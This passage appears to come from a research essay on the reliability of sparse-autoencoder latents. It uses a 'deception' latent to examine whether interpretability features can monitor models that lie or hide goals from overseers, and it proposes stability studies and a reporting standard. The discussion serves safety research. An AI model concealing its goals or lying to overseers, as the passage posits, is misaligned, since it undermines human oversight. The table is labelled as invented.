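The probability that a latent is real is 53% after one match and 59% after two, but never exceeds 60%. Retraining soon rules out accidental latents, but more seeds can't separate real latents from artifacts of the loss. Separating them requires changing something that affects the artifacts, such as the sparsity rule, or using a method without an SAE.

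We don't know how often artifacts recur in real SAEs. Stability collapsed when the language model had random weights, which suggests that data and loss alone don't make most latents recur. But that control can't rule out compound latents, which combine two directions the trained model learned. Such a latent could recur in every SAE trained on that model without appearing in SAEs trained on the random one.

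#### Tests that don't add up

Even tests that use unrelated methods don't always reinforce each other. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder case in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the other suspects for each trait. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Evidence that the murderer has one of these traits, taken alone, raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla to 60%, but evidence of both lowers it to 33%.

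Something similar could happen with a latent labeled "deception" that passes both a test of its label and a steering test. If latents for fictional villains often pass both tests, while latents for deception usually pass only one, then passing both would be evidence against the label. To find out, researchers would have to run both tests on latents whose meaning they already know.

### Two hasty inferences

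A latent can be stable without being real. Song and colleagues, who argue for measuring consistency, warn that consistent dictionaries can still produce plausible but unfaithful explanations, and that people might treat a high consistency score as a guarantee of truth.

A measurement can also be repeatable and wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined a test that switches off latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. With up to 500 latents switched off, repeated tests of the same SAE gave scores that typically varied by only about 6%. But the score fell as SAEs received more training. On synthetic data, where the true features were known, better SAEs tended to get lower scores when the test switched off many latents.

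Conversely, we can infer that an unstable latent isn't real only if real features nearly always recur, and often they don't. In the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, real features that shared a plane recurred only about 25% of the time. If we use that rate instead of 80% in the first calculation, a failure to recur lowers the probability that a latent is real from 30% to just 26%.

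Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more seeds had better explanations on average, so instability counts slightly against a latent. But an auditor who discarded every unstable latent would also discard some with good explanations.

### Are safety features less stable because they are rare?

Safety features may be less stable than most, because latents that rarely fire are less likely to recur and deception by an AI system is rare in ordinary text. In their discussion of ethics, Song and colleagues warn that consistency scores could lead researchers to overlook features for infrequent behaviours, minority groups or languages with little training data. In safety work, a rule that kept only stable latents might remove the ones an auditor most needs.

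A latent labelled "deception" could represent deception as a topic or a model's own deceptive behaviour. The topic is common, because novels, court reports and the news are full of lies. Examples of a model concealing its own goal from an overseer are much rarer, so the latent for the topic could be stable even if the one for the behaviour was not. How rare the behaviour is also depends on the SAE's training text. Transcripts of models that were caught lying would contain far more examples of it than web pages would.

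But stability depends on more than frequency. Many of the unstable latents in GPT-2 responded to spelling, and about 4.5 times as many stable latents as unstable ones had explanations with perfect scores. A deception latent would presumably respond to meaning more than spelling, so it should be more stable than its frequency alone suggests.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes frequent and semantically clear features as fairly stable, and rare or context-specific ones as much less stable. A latent for a model's own concealment might have a clear meaning but be tied to a rare context. In SAEs trained on web text, such latents seem likely to be less stable than average, while latents for deception as a topic seem likely to be about as stable as others. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the stability of either group.

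#### What evidence would settle it

A researcher could choose 100 safety-relevant latents by their labels before any retraining, and pair each with another latent that fires equally often. Comparing how often the two groups reappear after retraining would show whether safety latents are less stable than others that fire at the same frequency. Comparing the safety latents with the whole dictionary would show whether they are less stable overall. If only the second comparison found a difference, the likely explanation would be that safety latents fire less often.

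The study wouldn't need to be enormous. The GPT-2 results suggest that reappearance probabilities vary between latents with a standard deviation of roughly 0.35. If the latents vary independently, the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 then has a standard error of

$$0.35\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

A gap of 15 percentage points, such as 60% against 75%, would be three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. A useful estimate of each latent's own probability would require perhaps 20 retrained SAEs.

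To test more directly whether rarity causes the instability, researchers could add increasing amounts of text about deception to the SAE's training data, replacing other text to keep the total constant, and train several seeds at each level. If rarity is the cause, deception latents should recur across seeds more often as the proportion of deception text rises, while unrelated latents should change little.

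### Three readings of the same evidence

Researchers disagree about what unstable features mean for interpretability as a whole. Their positions are closer than their conclusions suggest, but they lead to different advice when a deception latent found in one autoencoder is missing from another.

#### Useful divisions

Paulo and Belrose think of an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. On this view, two SAEs can divide the same activations differently without either being wrong. Leask and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing SAEs with different dictionary sizes.

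In support of this view, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. If there were one true dictionary, we might expect SAEs to converge on it as they gained room for more features. However, Paulo and Belrose kept the amount of training text the same as the dictionaries grew, and they also found that longer training increases agreement, so the larger SAEs may have needed more training to converge.

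#### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They point to TopK SAEs that reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between seeds, and argue that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. In reply to the first view, they accept that perfect agreement may be out of reach but argue that even a practical decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. Anyone who uses a feature for steering or unlearning, for example, assumes that it is more than an accident of one run.

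They also answer critics who fear that demanding stability would discourage exploration. They say single runs are fine for exploring, but a claim that supports safety verification needs a measured level of stability. They do not expect the field to correct itself without deliberate effort, because researchers often fail to report instability.

Song and colleagues give a weaker reply to critics who would prefer to study circuits and other higher-level structures. They answer that circuits built on shifting features are themselves suspect. That is a real risk, but higher-level descriptions can be more robust than their parts. Wimsatt argues that many different low-level states often correspond to the same high-level one, so most small changes make no difference at the higher level. For example, the pressure of a gas stays the same when two of its molecules swap places. Similarly, a monitor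 that combines hundreds of latents might flag the same lies with either of two dictionaries, even if they have few latents in common.

#### Stable regions

This possibility fits the view of Gerasimov and colleagues, who think that seed dependence often reflects different choices of directions within the same region. On this view, an unstable latent can be part of something reproducible that we miss when we compare latents one by one.

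They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent. They still hope to develop methods that recover identifiable features within the shared regions, and to find out which parts of the model produce those regions. Until then, a region with hundreds of dimensions is too large for an auditor to learn much about deception from it.

#### Where they part

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing results for different models, dictionary sizes and measures. Latents can also be consistent across seeds even if no dictionary is canonical. In the GPT-2 experiments by Leask and colleagues, nearly all latents reappeared with a new seed, but many latents in a larger dictionary were new.

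Researchers disagree mainly about what a missing match means. Suppose a deception latent found in one SAE has no match in a second. Paulo and Belrose would see the second SAE as another way of dividing the activations and ask which dictionary is more useful. Song and colleagues would take the mismatch as a sign of a problem with the training method and try to improve it before anyone relied on the latent. Gerasimov and colleagues would check whether other latents in the second SAE cover the same region.

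Better training could help decide between these views. If it made safety latents recur across seeds, sizes and designs, that would support Song and colleagues' optimism and weaken the view that latents are merely useful. If the latents kept changing while combinations of them still detected the same lies, that would strengthen the case for studying regions. The results so far are mixed, since longer training made GPT-2's latents more stable overall but left some unstable.

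### What a report of a deception feature should include

Researchers can follow the same reporting standard whichever view they hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds, trying several SAE designs and comparing SAE features with other methods. It also lists three causal tests: whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether its effects match the concept (specificity). For a latent labelled "deception", a report should include:

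- how the researchers found the latent, how many dictionaries they searched, and the full configuration of each
- the number of new seeds, and whether the order of the training text changed as well
- at least one smaller and one larger dictionary, with several seeds at each size
- how often the latent recurred, with a confidence interval and the encoder and decoder cosines of each match
- how far the matched latents fire on the same texts, including lies told by the model itself
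- the effects of steering in each dictionary, in both directions and at several strengths, with random directions for comparison
- the performance of a linear probe on the same examples

Benchmarks also need repeated runs. Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, and on several tests the best design was different for each seed. He also estimated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. By his estimates for a Gemma SAE, three of the four differences Gerasimov and colleagues found between their pooled and ordinary dictionaries would be too small to be reliable.

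Retraining a dictionary with millions of latents ten times may be too expensive. Song and colleagues accept that a team applying an existing SAE design might do better to spend its budget on longer training, but say the team should then report the missing comparison as a limitation. A small research group could instead retrain a smaller SAE, though the results might not apply to the large one.

As an illustration, the main results for an invented deception latent might look like this:

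| | Same size, 10 new seeds | Quarter of the size, 5 seeds | Four times the size, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs with a decoder match | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Typical share of the original latent's firings that the match also covers | 90% | 95% | 40% |
| SAEs in which steering with the match makes the model lie more | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Eight matches in ten seeds give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the probability that the latent reappears, so it recurs fairly often but may not be stable. In the largest dictionaries, the direction always reappears and steering still works, but the latent doesn't fire on most of the texts that activated the original, which suggests absorption. A developer who steers with the latent could probably move to a larger dictionary, but one who uses it as a monitor would first have to find the narrower latents that now fire on the missing texts.

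For the two same-size SAEs without a match, the researchers should test whether a combination of other latents flags the same texts and has the same effect under steering. If it does, those SAEs still capture the model's information about deception but divide it into latents differently.
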